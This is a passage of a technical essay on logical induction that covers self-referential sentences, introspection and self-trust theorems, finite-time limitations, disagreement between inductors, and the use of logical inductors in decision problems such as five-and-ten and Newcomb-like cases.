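But a trader's profit per share doesn't shrink towards zero as the price gets closer to 50 cents. At 49.9 cents a buyer still makes 50.1 cents, and at exactly 50 cents the sentence is false, so a seller makes 50 cents. A trader that could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at every price from 50 cents up would win at least 50 cents per share at any price.

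The ban on discontinuous trades matters here. A permitted trader might, for example, buy one share at 49 cents or less, sell one share at 51 cents or more, and buy $100(0.5 - x)$ shares at any price $x$ in between, where a negative number means a sale. It makes no trade at 50 cents, so it makes no profit there.

Any reasoner that commits to one exact price a day, however capable, would lose to the discontinuous trader, so no reasoner could meet a criterion that allowed such traders. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the continuity requirement for the inductor's resistance to paradox, and suspect that other limited reasoners could use the same method.

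The price can't stay at 50 cents either, because every $\chi_n$ would then be false and a trader could profit by always selling, whatever the price. Suppose such a trader always sells a fifth of a share, alongside the gradual trader just described. Their combined demand is $100(0.5 - x) - 0.2$, which is zero at 49.8 cents. At that price $\chi_n$ is true, and the seller loses about 10 cents. A trader that always bought a fifth of a share would push the price up to 50.2 cents, where $\chi_n$ is false, and would lose about as much. So the price ends up sometimes slightly below 50 cents and sometimes at or slightly above it, and it stays so close to 50 cents that no efficient trader can make unlimited profits by guessing which it will be.

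If $p$ is 0.8 instead, the price approaches 80 cents, and the theorem on calibration implies that the share of true sentences among $\chi_1, \dots, \chi_n$ keeps returning arbitrarily close to 80 per cent. In this sense 80 per cent is a reasonable probability for the claim that today's price is slightly below 80 cents. Each $\chi_n$ is still either true or false, and anyone with enough time can find out which by running the inductor's program up to day $n$. The inductor's own price for $\chi_n$ moves to 0 or 1 on later days, once the deductive process has settled the sentence. The limit of $p$ therefore applies to the sequence formed by taking the price of each $\chi_n$ on day $n$. The theorem doesn't guarantee a sensible price for a single paradoxical sentence that the reasoner meets on day 5, before it has learned the pattern.

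### What the inductor knows about its current prices

The introspection theorem covers ordinary sentences as well as paradoxical ones. Let $\varphi_1, \varphi_2, \dots$ be a sequence of sentences that a program can efficiently write out. Let $a_n$ and $b_n$ be probabilities that an efficient program can specify, possibly as continuous functions of the market's prices. Then for any efficiently computable margins $\delta_n > 0$ that shrink to zero, there are errors $\varepsilon_n > 0$ that also shrink to zero, such that on every day $n$:

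- if $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ lies between $a_n + \delta_n$ and $b_n - \delta_n$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}a_n < \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < b_n\text{”}) > 1 - \varepsilon_n$;
- if $\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n)$ lies outside the interval from $a_n - \delta_n$ to $b_n + \delta_n$, then $\mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}a_n < \mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) < b_n\text{”}) < \varepsilon_n$.

The inductor learns to recognize whether its current price for a sentence is in a given range, unless the price is within a small margin of either end. Suppose the range is 70 to 90 cents and the margin on day $n$ is $1/n$ dollars, so that on day 1,000 it is a tenth of a cent. If $\varphi_n$ costs 75 cents that day, the inductor should be nearly certain that its price is in the range, and if $\varphi_n$ costs 65 cents, nearly certain that it isn't. The theorem gives no guarantee if $\varphi_n$ costs 70.05 cents, because that price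 is within the margin.

A reasoner can know its prices on the day it sets them because a trading strategy is a formula in that day's prices. A trader can therefore offer to buy the sentence "my price for $\varphi_n$ is between 70 and 90 cents" if $\varphi_n$ costs about 75 cents. The algorithm has to find prices for both sentences together that leave this trader nothing to gain.

The gap at the edges keeps the theorem compatible with the paradoxical sentences. When $p = 0.5$, the inductor becomes nearly certain that its price for $\chi_n$ is between 49 and 51 cents. But the claim that this price is below 50 cents is provably equivalent to $\chi_n$, and the inductor gives it a probability of about 50 per cent.

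As with the paradoxical sentences, the theorem doesn't guarantee accurate self-knowledge about one particular sentence on one particular day.

### Trust in its future beliefs

In classical probability theory, a reasoner's current belief is the average of the beliefs it expects to have after seeing new evidence. A detective who is sure that tomorrow's evidence will prove Miss Scarlet guilty should already believe that she is. This rule covers changes of mind that come from observation but not from further thought, because the theory assumes a logically omniscient reasoner, which already knows everything that follows from its beliefs.

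To state the corresponding result for logical inductors, Garrabrant and colleagues define the reasoner's expectation of an unknown quantity $X$ between 0 and 1 as

$$\mathbb{E}_n(X) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{P}_n(\text{“}X > i/n\text{”})$$

Let $f(n)$ be some day after day $n$, given by a function that isn't too hard to compute. Then

$$\mathbb{P}_n(\varphi_n) - \mathbb{E}_n\big(\text{“}\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)\text{”}\big) \to 0$$

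If the inductor assigns equal probability to its price for $\varphi_n$ being 20 or 90 cents on a later day $f(n)$, its price on day $n$ should be about 55 cents. The proof works backwards from day $f(n)$. On that day the inductor can estimate its own price for $\varphi_n$ almost exactly, by introspection, so that price and its expectation of the price nearly agree. If the two were far apart on day $n$, a trader could profit by buying the cheaper one, selling the more expensive one, and closing both positions on day $f(n)$.

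This only says that the inductor doesn't expect its beliefs to move in a predictable direction. The self-trust theorem adds that it would accept its future beliefs if it learned what they were. Roughly,

$$\mathbb{P}_{\text{now}}\big(\varphi \mid \mathbb{P}_{\text{later}}(\varphi) > p\big) \gtrsim p$$

For example, even if the inductor now gives $\varphi$ a probability of 10 per cent, its probability for $\varphi$ given that it will later be more than 95 per cent confident in $\varphi$ should be at least about 95 per cent.

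The exact statement replaces the condition "later price above $p$" with a gradual switch. Let $\mathrm{Ind}_\delta(x > p)$ be 0 when $x$ is at most $p$, 1 when $x$ is at least $p + \delta$, and rise in a straight line between them. Let $\mathbb{1}(\varphi)$ be 1 if $\varphi$ is true and 0 if it is false. Then, for efficiently computable margins $\delta_n > 0$ and probabilities $p_n$ that may depend on the market's prices,

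$$\mathbb{E}_n\Big(\text{“}\mathbb{1}(\varphi_n) \cdot \mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\text{”}\Big) \;\gtrsim_n\; p_n \cdot \mathbb{E}_n\Big(\text{“}\mathrm{Ind}_{\delta_n}\big(\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n) > p_n\big)\text{”}\Big)$$

where $\gtrsim_n$ means that the left side is at least the right side, apart from an error that shrinks to zero. Dividing both sides by the expectation on the right gives the rough version.

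The switch has to be gradual because complete deference would sometimes be a mistake. Let $\varphi_n$ be equivalent to "my price for this sentence on day $f(n)$ will be below 50 cents". If the later price is exactly 50 cents, then $\varphi_n$ is false, so an inductor that conditions on that price shouldn't adopt it as its own probability. The inductor correctly gives $\varphi_n$ a very low probability conditional on a later price of exactly 50 cents, and about one half conditional on a price extremely close to 50 cents.

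The division also shows that the theorem guarantees little about how the inductor would treat a future opinion that it considers very unlikely. Suppose $p_n$ is 0.95 and the remaining error is 0.01. If the inductor assigns a 20 per cent probability to the switch being on, the conditional probability is at least $(0.19 - 0.01)/0.2$, or 90 per cent. If it assigns only 1 per cent, the inequality guarantees nothing about the conditional probability.

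The later price $\mathbb{P}_{f(n)}(\varphi_n)$ is the output of a fixed program, so the theorem is about trust in a mathematical fact about that program. It doesn't cover an embedded agent, such as a robot, that runs the program on hardware that somebody might damage before day $f(n)$.

### Belief in the consistency of its own axioms

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem prevents Peano arithmetic, if it is consistent, from proving its own consistency. An inductor that reasons from these axioms nevertheless comes to trust them in a limited way. Let $\mathrm{Con}(m)$ be the sentence "no proof of a contradiction from the axioms has $m$ or fewer symbols". For any computable function $f$, however fast it grows,

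$$\lim_{n \to \infty} \mathbb{P}_n\big(\mathrm{Con}(f(n))\big) = 1$$

This follows from the inductor's ability to learn patterns before the proofs arrive. If the axioms are consistent, they prove $\mathrm{Con}(m)$ for each $m$, because one can list every proof of length $m$ and check that none ends in a contradiction. The list may be extremely long, but a program can quickly write down the sentence "$\mathrm{Con}(f(n))$".

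The sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent" makes the same claim for all $m$ at once. The axioms neither prove nor refute it, so its limiting price is strictly between 0 and 1, and isn't guaranteed to be high. The axioms allow "non-standard" numbers, which are larger than every ordinary number, and one of these could encode a supposed proof of a contradiction. The deductive process never rules this out. The inductor therefore becomes confident in each finite case, which the axioms can prove, but never becomes certain of the general sentence. This does not conflict with Gödel's theorem, which concerns proofs of the general sentence.

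Garrabrant and colleagues admit that this kind of trust is unimpressive by itself, since a reasoner could achieve it by assuming that every theory is consistent until it finds a contradiction. But the inductor also learns to distrust inconsistent theories. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of them, the inductor's probability on day $n$ that the $n$th theory is inconsistent approaches 1, even if the shortest contradictions are far too long to find by then. An inductor over Peano arithmetic can also learn to trust finite proofs in stronger theories, such as the standard axioms of set theory, if those theories are consistent.

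Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, prove that making an inductor certain of every general sentence once it accepts all the instances would require it to match arithmetical truth. If a coherent assignment over Peano arithmetic gives every "for all" sentence the limit of the probabilities of its instances taken together, then it must give probability 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. By Tarski's theorem, no formula of arithmetic can define such an assignment, so no program can compute it. Tarski's theorem doesn't rule out the inductor's limiting probabilities, partly because they don't match arithmetical truth and are 1 or 0 only for sentences that the axioms prove or refute.

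### The earlier probabilistic truth predicate

Three years before logical induction, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász had already found a way for probabilities to describe themselves. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) announced their result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. They add a symbol $P$ to a formal language and look for a coherent assignment of probabilities to all its sentences, including those that contain $P$. The assignment should satisfy a reflection principle: for every sentence $\varphi$ and all rational numbers $a$ and $b$,

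$$a < P(\varphi) < b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(\text{“}a < P(\varphi) < b\text{”}\big) = 1$$

*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* explains that the arrow goes only one way because an arrow in both directions would bring back the contradiction about $G$. Under the weaker principle, the assignment gives probability 1 to its own values lying within any interval around them, however narrow, but it can't give probability 1 to the exact value. A sentence equivalent to "$P$ gives this sentence a probability below $p$" gets probability exactly $p$, the number that an inductor's prices approach. Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates this in *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* with a threshold of 30 per cent. The assignment gives probability 1 to the sentence's probability being extremely close to 30 per cent, with a 30 per cent chance that it is a tiny bit below and a 70 per cent chance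 that it is a tiny bit above. In the comments, a coauthor of the paper defended the loss of exactness by pointing out that programmers don't rely on exact comparisons of decimal numbers either.

The proof also resembles the construction of a logical inductor in that it uses a fixed-point theorem. It maps each assignment $P'$ to the set of coherent assignments that give probability 1 to every correct interval statement about $P'$. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a relative of Brouwer's, shows that some assignment belongs to its own set, so it gives probability 1 to every correct interval statement about itself. The paper concludes that Tarski's result is in a sense "an artifact of the infinite precision demanded by reasoning about complete certainty".

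But this proof doesn't give a way to compute the assignment, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. He and his co-authors wanted to understand how an AI system could trust a successor that uses equally strong mathematics, and he thought they would need a computable version first. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which reports joint work with Sam Eisenstat, later gave a partial solution. It describes an assignment that satisfies the reflection principle for its own defining formula. A program can approach this assignment by successive guesses, but there is no way to tell how close each guess is. The construction works by preventing the axioms from proving much about the assignment, which makes it less useful to an agent trying to reason about itself.

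No computable assignment of probabilities to the sentences of Peano arithmetic can be fully coherent. If a program could compute coherent probabilities to any desired precision, we could run it on any sentence until it ruled out either 0 or 1 as the probability. It would rule out 0 for every provable sentence and 1 for every refutable one, but it is a theorem that no program can separate these two sets. Logical induction avoids this obstacle because only the limit of its prices has to be coherent.

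Christiano's assignment also can't give probability 1 to the general statement that it satisfies the reflection principle, because this leads to a contradiction. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* extends this result to any positive probability for the conjunction of a version of that statement and a statement of the assignment's own coherence. An assignment therefore can't start with a small probability that it is reliable and raise it by updating, as had been hoped. The introspection theorem for logical inductors also works case by case, so it doesn't show that an inductor ever assigns high probability to a general statement of its own accuracy.

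Mercier and colleagues end by looking for a computable probability function that learns logical relations instead of knowing them all in advance. They don't discuss logical induction, but a logical inductor does learn these relations. However, it is a sequence of belief states, each of which is incoherent because it assigns probability zero to all but finitely many theorems.

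## What the criterion leaves open at any finite time

Nearly all the theorems about logical inductors describe what happens as the number of days grows without limit. They guarantee very little about any particular day, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove. If you replace a logical inductor's beliefs on day 23 with a price of zero for every sentence, including "1 + 1 = 2", the altered sequence is still a logical inductor. A sequence that starts with a million days of nonsense and then continues with a logical inductor's prices is also a logical inductor.

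The criterion allows bad prices on any finite number of days, because a trader exploits the market only if its plausible gains grow without bound. On day 23 a trader could get a thousand shares in theorems for nothing, but it would make only \$1,000. Any finite number of such days would still add only a finite amount to its gains.

The proof has to account for traders that keep using old prices. Suppose a trader buys $x$ shares every day, where $x$ is the price of some sentence on day 1. Changing that price changes all its later trades. So Garrabrant and his co-authors take a trader that exploits one of the two sequences and build a copy to trade against the other. The copy's program contains the first sequence's early prices and uses them in place of the real ones. Once the two sequences agree, the trader and its copy make identical trades, so their winnings never differ by more than a fixed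 amount, and the copy exploits the second sequence too.

On a given day, a logical inductor may assign a probability of 100 per cent to the false claim that Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four, though it will correct the mistake later. The probabilities it assigns can even violate the rules of probability. On day 17 it might give "$\varphi$ and $\psi$" a probability of 12 per cent and $\psi$ alone a probability of 1 per cent. The usual formula would put the probability of $\varphi$ given $\psi$ at 1,200 per cent, so the definition in *Logical Induction* caps conditional probabilities at 100 per cent.

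It also follows that no finite record of a reasoner's beliefs can show whether it is a logical inductor.

### How long the learning takes

The theorems do guarantee one kind of speed. If a program can efficiently list a sequence of theorems, it can also list only the 1st, 4th, 9th, 16th and so on. An inductor learns to assign high probability to the $n$th entry on this shorter list by day $n$, so if it has learned the pattern by day 1,000, it already assigns high probability to the millionth theorem on the original list. But the criterion doesn't limit how long the inductor takes to learn the pattern.

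For Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm, the traders' weights do limit how long mispricing can last, but the limit is very weak. The patient trader described earlier buys underpriced theorems at 60 cents on days that are powers of two, when its previous share has already paid out. It never risks more than 60 cents, so its budgeted copies all trade freely. If it is tenth on the algorithm's list, those copies together make up 1/1,024 of the firm. The firm can gain at most \$1 over all time, and its other traders can lose at most \$2, so the tenth trader can make up to 3 × 1,024 = \$3,072. At a profit of 40 cents a share, that allows 7,680 purchases at the wrong price, the last on a day whose number has more than 2,300 digits. Other traders may correct the price much sooner, but this one can't guarantee it, and most useful programs would come far later than tenth on the list.

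No logical inductor can have a computable deadline that covers every sentence. Suppose a program could take any sentence and any margin, and name a day after which the inductor's price stays within that margin of \$1 if the sentence is a theorem. We could then take any sentence and search in parallel for a proof and for a missed deadline, meaning a price that is outside some margin after the day named for that margin. If the sentence is a theorem, we would find a proof. If it isn't, its limiting price is below \$1, so we would find a missed deadline. This would tell us which sentences are theorems, and no program can do that for a theory as rich as Peano arithmetic.

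I don't think this result counts against logical induction in particular. A reasoner that gives every sentence a probability of zero until it sees a proof has no computable deadline either, because no program can compute in advance how long to look for a proof. The result also doesn't rule out useful deadlines for narrower classes of sentences. Garrabrant and his co-authors expect a trade-off between how long an inductor runs each day and how quickly its prices converge, but leave the details as an open problem.

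*Logical Induction* describes the running time of its algorithm as "abysmal". The running time isn't fully specified, because it depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and candidate prices. The daily search for prices is enormous even in a small case. If the firm trades only 20 sentences, and prices in whole cents are precise enough, there are more than $10^{40}$ ways to price them and about a million combinations of truth values to check for each pricing.

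### Two questions about the digits of π

How much the criterion requires of a reasoner depends on what a trader can compute in time. For example, a trader can spend any amount of time polynomial in $n$ on its strategy for day $n$, which is enough to compute the $n$th decimal digit of π. On that day it can buy the sentence "the $n$th decimal digit of π is a 7" if it is true and sell it if it is false. If the price were always 10 cents, the trader would make 90 cents on each true sentence and 10 cents on each false one once the proofs arrived. The inductor's price therefore has to approach \$1 when the digit is a 7 and zero when it isn't.

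Suppose we replace the $n$th digit with the digit at position $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$, where $\mathrm{Ack}$ is the Ackermann function, a computable function that grows extremely fast. In its usual version, the first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, and the fourth is a number too long to write out in the observable universe. The sentences are still easy to write down, because a program can write the position as $\mathrm{Ack}(n,n)$ without computing it. But no known method could compute the digits by day $n$. If no efficient trader can predict them another way, and a tenth of them are 7s, the price on day $n$ approaches 10 cents.

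The trader in the proof buys whenever the price is too low, but never holds more than one unsettled share in total. So if it buys a whole share on day 4, it can't buy another until the deductive process has worked out the digit at that position, which is too large a number to write out. The price does eventually approach 10 cents, but this trader would take inconceivably long to push it there.

One complaint from 2026 is that the criterion demands far too much of a bounded mind. On this view, the digits of π show no pattern that anyone could use to guess the next one, so a sensible reasoner would give each binary digit a probability of 1/2 until it had calculated that digit. Requiring it to know the $n$th digit by day $n$ would be absurd.

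The two examples partly answer this complaint. By day $n$ an inductor has had ample time to calculate the $n$th digit instead of guessing it from the earlier ones, since it has more computing time than any of the traders. Where the calculation would take too long, the criterion requires the same estimate that a sensible reasoner would give.

The complaint is more convincing about the range of things an inductor has to learn. By the same argument, an inductor must learn to predict the $n$th digit of $e$, the $n$th digit of $\sqrt{2}$ and the $n$th output of every other efficient program by day $n$, whether or not anyone will ever ask for them. A person with limited time would choose which of these to work out, but an inductor can't permanently leave any out. I think the criterion therefore requires too much in the long run, though it requires nothing in the short run. An inductor that can't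 predict any of these digits on day one billion hasn't violated it.

### Inductors that disagree

The algorithm works whatever order it lists the traders in, but the order affects the prices because each place further down the list halves a trader's weight in the firm. In the earlier example, one trader bought below 90 cents, the other sold above 50, and their trades balanced at 70 cents because they had equal weights. If the buyer is one place ahead of the seller, its trades count double and the price is about 77 cents. If the seller is one place ahead, the price is about 63 cents. If the buyer is 20 places ahead, the price is almost exactly 90 cents.

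All of these orders produce logical inductors. If the axioms settle the sentence, the inductors eventually agree about it, but before then they can disagree by any amount. Any list of prices for day $n$ belongs to some logical inductor, because an existing inductor still satisfies the criterion after its prices for that day are replaced with the list.

Two logical inductors can disagree forever about a sentence that the axioms don't settle. Suppose the language contains symbols for an endless stream of bits that the axioms don't constrain. For any probability distribution over such streams and any finite list of yes-or-no questions that each concern finitely many bits, some logical inductor has limiting probabilities within 1 per cent of those given by the distribution. So one inductor may become almost certain that the first hundred bits are all 1 and another that they are all 0, although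 each would revise its probabilities if the deductive process revealed the bits. AIXI's dependence on the choice of universal machine is a similar problem. Some researchers interpret the order of the traders as something like an agent's biases or preferences.

Averaging the prices of two inductors doesn't always give a third inductor. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* constructs a counterexample in response to a question from Sam Eisenstat. It starts with any inductor and the paradoxical sentences about that inductor's prices, which the inductor learns to price at about 50 cents. It then builds a second inductor that resists exploitation by a larger class of traders, including some with enough time to run the first inductor and check whether each sentence is true. The second inductor's prices approach \$1 for the true sentences and zero for the false ones.

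The average price is therefore about 75 cents for a true sentence and 25 cents for a false one. A trader given these averages doesn't need to run either inductor. It can buy the sentences priced at about 75 cents and sell those priced at about 25 cents, gaining about 25 cents on each trade.

Eisenstat also asked whether averages of limiting prices are always the limiting prices of some inductor. *SamEisenstat comments on The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* gives a short argument that they are not. Inductors are computable, so there are countably many inductors and limits, but two different limits have uncountably many weighted averages. The argument leaves open whether every average with computable weights is the limit of an inductor.

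### One deductive process or all of them

A reasoner that held a logical inductor's limiting prices from the first day would fail the criterion, even though those prices might seem to be the ideal that logical inductors approximate. *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* proves that any reasoner whose beliefs never change fails it.

Suppose a reasoner permanently treats a stream of bits as fair coin flips, and the deductive process never reveals any of them. On day $m$ a trader spends $2^{-m}$ dollars on shares in "the first $2m$ bits are all 1". Each share costs $2^{-2m}$ dollars, so it gets $2^m$ of them. The trader never spends more than \$1 in total, but in the plausible world where every bit is 1, its shares are worth \$2, \$6, \$14, and so on without limit. For other constant beliefs, the trader looks for a stream where shares in a claim about the opening bits keep getting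 cheaper as the claim covers more bits. A logical inductor can prevent this by changing its prices as the trader works through the sentences.

This result troubled some readers, who expected updating to lead towards maximal knowledge. I find it odd but not very damaging. The trader's fortune exists only in one plausible world, to which the reasoner gives a probability of zero, and believing forever that an unobserved coin is fair isn't obviously irrational. This suggests the criterion is slightly too strict.

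In a forum discussion of the problem, one researcher described a weaker criterion that permits constant beliefs. He argued that both this criterion and the original are too easy to meet when they concern a single deductive process. If the process is a webcam feed and the reasoner's program already contains the whole feed, the reasoner can meet them without learning anything from the feed.

On this argument, a better test is whether one method of setting prices, using only what the deductive process has revealed so far, works for every deductive process. The algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues passes because it uses only $D_1, \dots, D_n$ to set the prices for day $n$, and their proof covers every deductive process. Constant beliefs fail. For example, if the price of a sentence stays at 50 cents forever, a trader can exploit it under any deductive process that proves the sentence.

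The researcher also recalled an unpublished proof, mostly by Eisenstat, that a method which meets the weak criterion for every deductive process also meets the original one, though he thought it might need further technical assumptions. If the proof is right, the choice of criterion matters little for methods that must work for every process. This would mildly support realism, because a definition is less likely to be arbitrary if a different starting point leads to the same class of methods. But it would not make the inductors agree with one another, because the algorithm meets the criterion with its traders in any order.

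### Weaker and cheaper versions

The most direct way to weaken the criterion is to allow fewer traders. With only linear-time traders, an inductor might not have to assign high probability to the correct $n$th digit of π on day $n$, because the fastest known methods for computing that digit take slightly longer than linear time. It would still have to do so for the digit at position $\sqrt{n}$.

Another suggestion is to admit only traders with short programs, so that the inductor learns real patterns and ignores arbitrary ones. I doubt this would help with the complaint about π, since a very short program can compute its digits.

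Garrabrant and his co-authors propose an experiment that limits the domain, uses a small collection of fast traders, and finds roughly stable prices with standard methods such as gradient descent. A computer could run this version, but it would lose the guarantee against all efficient traders. They leave open whether the result would respect logical patterns well in practice.

Approximation can also fail when a market uses it to settle bets. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers sentences that no finite amount of checking can confirm or refute. One obvious method replaces such a sentence on day $t$ with a version about numbers up to $t$, which a program can check. This method fails for "some number is at least as large as every number", which is false even though its version for numbers up to $t$ is true every day, because $t$ itself is such a number. The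 paper proves that no straightforward computable method of this kind works.

The lack of guarantees at finite times matters most to an agent that must answer one question by a deadline. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, discusses programs that cooperate with an opponent if they can prove within a fixed budget that the opponent will cooperate. Such a program either finds the proof or doesn't, and the introduction presents logical induction as a precise way to hold intermediate degrees of confidence during the search. But the criterion allows any probability for "this opponent will cooperate" on the day the program has to choose.

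*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023) applies a different criterion directly to choices. It also doesn't assume logical omniscience, but it doesn't require a price for every sentence. The agent must test each efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that keep their promises of high rewards. Agents with limited computing power can meet this criterion too. But "infinitely often" sets no deadline for the first test, so an agent could ignore a good hypothesis for any finite length of time and still meet the criterion.

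## Choosing actions with a logical inductor

A reasoner can assign accurate probabilities to sentences and still choose badly, because a choice depends on what would happen under each option, including the options it will never take. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take either \$5 or \$10. An agent that wants as much money as possible should take the \$10, but one that reasons about its own source code may take the \$5 because it believes that taking the \$10 would get it nothing, and it never tests this belief.

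AIXI can also hold a false belief about an action it never tries, and a dogmatic prior can use such a belief to keep it from ever trying the action. But each of AIXI's hypotheses is a program that takes an action as input and returns a reward, so asking what a different action would do at least has a clear meaning. Demski and Garrabrant point out that an embedded agent's environment is not a function of this kind, because it contains the agent. The agent's source code determines which amount it takes. If the code makes it take the \$5, then "the agent takes the \$10" is a false mathematical statement, and a false statement logically implies anything.

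This can mislead an agent that acts on proofs. Let $S$ be the sentence "if I take the \$5, I get \$5, and if I take the \$10, I get nothing". Suppose the agent searches for a proof of $S$, takes the \$5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the \$10. If it finds a proof, it takes the \$5 and gets \$5, so the first half of $S$ is true. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the \$10 and an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove "if $S$ has a proof, then $S$ is true". By Löb's theorem, a system that proves this about a sentence also proves the sentence. So $S$ has a proof, and given enough time to search, the agent finds it and takes the \$5.

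### Conditional bets that never pay

Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, describes the obvious way to replace proofs with a logical inductor's probabilities. Let $A_n$ be the amount the agent takes on day $n$, and let its utility be $U_n = A_n/10$, so that \$5 counts as 0.5 and \$10 as 1. The agent compares the inductor's expectations conditional on each action:

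$$A_n = \begin{cases} 5 & \text{if } \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 5) > \mathbb{E}_n(U_n \mid A_n = 10) \\ 10 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With some logical inductors, this agent settles on the \$5 and never leaves it.

The inductor learns the theorem "if I take the \$10, I get \$10". But a share in that theorem also pays out when the agent takes the \$5, so its high price doesn't determine how much the agent expects to get if it takes the \$10. That expectation depends on the ratio of two prices that may both be tiny. Suppose "I take the \$10" costs 1 cent and "I take the \$10 and get \$10" costs a tenth of a cent. Then the inductor assigns only a 10 per cent probability to getting \$10 if the agent takes the \$10. If the only other possible result of taking the \$10 is getting nothing, the agent expects \$1 from taking the \$10 and \$5 from taking the \$5.

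A better-informed trader can buy one share of the second sentence and cover the cost by selling a tenth of a share of the first. If the agent takes the \$10, the trader gains 90 cents. If the agent takes the \$5, both shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. Because the agent always takes the \$5, the trader never profits, and the bad price doesn't violate the criterion.

In Garrabrant's construction, a single trader starts with most of the wealth. It uses conditional bets to keep the expected utility of taking the \$5 near 0.5 and of taking the \$10 near 0. The estimate for the \$5 is accurate, and the bets on the \$10 are called off because the agent doesn't take it, so the trader loses nothing and can repeat the strategy the next day. This assumes that each day's result is known by the following day. If results take longer, the trader can bet on a sparser set of days.

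The advantage doesn't have to be large. Swapping two neighbours on the algorithm's list of traders can decide whether the agent ever takes the \$10. Suppose two traders deal in the bet that the \$10 pays in full, which costs $q$ dollars and pays \$1. A pessimistic trader sells $q$ of these bets and an accurate one buys $1-q$. If the pessimistic trader is one place ahead on the list, its trades count double and the market balances when $2q = 1-q$. Then $q$ is a third, so the agent expects \$3.33 from the \$10 and takes the \$5. If the pessimistic trader is ten places ahead, the agent expects only about 1 cent. If instead the accurate trader is one place ahead, the agent expects \$6.67 and takes the \$10, so the pessimistic trader begins to lose money and the false belief disappears.

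A commenter on Garrabrant's post pointed out that agents with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any program will finish, solve the five-and-ten problem without any special rule. He concluded that the fault lies in the approximation and not in the ideal. Sam Eisenstat replied that an inductor can also solve this case if it obeys the rules of propositional logic every day and gives probability 1 to whatever has been proved. "I take the \$10 and get nothing" then has a probability of exactly zero, so the ratio can't go wrong. But this fix needs a proof of what each action yields, and the inductor was meant for decisions where no such proof is available in time. An embedded agent can't use a halting oracle either, since no computer can implement one.

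### Forcing the agent to try both

Garrabrant considers making the agent explore. Before comparing expectations, the agent checks whether the inductor gives either action a probability below some small number $\varepsilon$, and takes that action if so. As with the paradoxical sentences about the inductor's own probabilities, the probability of the neglected action approaches $\varepsilon$. The agent takes that action on roughly a fraction $\varepsilon$ of days, and the inductor cannot predict which days those will be.

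With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, an agent that keeps taking the \$5 must still take the \$10 on about one day in 100. If a trader with a \$3 budget sells one bet a day on the \$10 for almost nothing, it must stop after the third day on which the agent takes the \$10. The inductor then learns what the \$10 pays, and the agent eventually takes it on about 99 days in 100, for an average of \$9.95.

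Keeping the market's probability for each action above some minimum, as another commenter suggested, isn't enough. Eisenstat answered that a conditional bet is called off unless the agent actually takes the action, so the pessimistic trader would keep its money.

Exploration is dangerous when one of the options is a disaster. An agent that makes a thousand decisions a day and explores once in a thousand would choose something terrible about once a day. In *What would I do?*, a talk on algorithms that predict their own output, Garrabrant (2020) agreed with a questioner that the rule is "awful", but called it the best tool available for this kind of problem.

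An agent could explore less as it learns, but some rates of decrease let traders prevent exploration. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is $1/n$ on day $n$, and consider only days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. A rich trader makes the neglected action look worthless on those days. A second trader holds the probability of that action just above $1/n$, so the exploration rule never applies. The second trader's shares never pay out, but buying one on each of these days costs only slightly more than $\tfrac12 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac18 + \dots = 1$ dollar in total. A third trader keeps the expected utility of the usual action just above zero, so the agent prefers it. No trader loses more than a fixed sum, and the agent never tries the neglected action on those days.

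In the comments on *What would I do?*, Garrabrant explains that the same trick works against any rate of decline that a program can compute quickly. The agent has to explore infinitely often on every simple subset of days. It can do this while the share of days on which it explores goes to zero, so the long-run loss in the five-and-ten problem disappears, but the risk from a single disastrous trial remains. Another commenter thought people need fewer trials because they assume the world runs on simple rules, which an agent that allows for any computable environment can't take for granted.

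### When a trial differs from a choice

Even where trials are harmless, they can teach the agent the wrong lesson. Suppose the agent gets whatever it takes, plus a bonus of \$100 multiplied by the probability that the inductor gives to its taking the \$5. Garrabrant notes that this is basically Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor rewards people it expects to pass up a smaller sum. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 per cent, the payoffs are:

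| What the agent usually takes | Bonus | Total if it takes the \$5 | Total if it takes the \$10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| \$5 | \$99 | \$104 | \$109 |
| \$10 | \$1 | \$6 | \$11 |

The agent would earn far more if it habitually took the \$5. But the inductor can't predict which days are trials, so the bonus each day is the same whichever amount the agent takes. In every trial, taking the \$10 therefore earns \$5 more than taking the \$5, and the agent ends up with about \$11 a day.

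The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma, where two players each gain by betraying the other but do better if both cooperate. Suppose the agent plays against an opponent of similar ability that tries to imitate it. If they begin by cooperating, the agent's occasional trial betrayals happen while the opponent is still cooperating, so betrayal looks better than cooperation. The agent therefore learns to betray, and the opponent comes to expect this.

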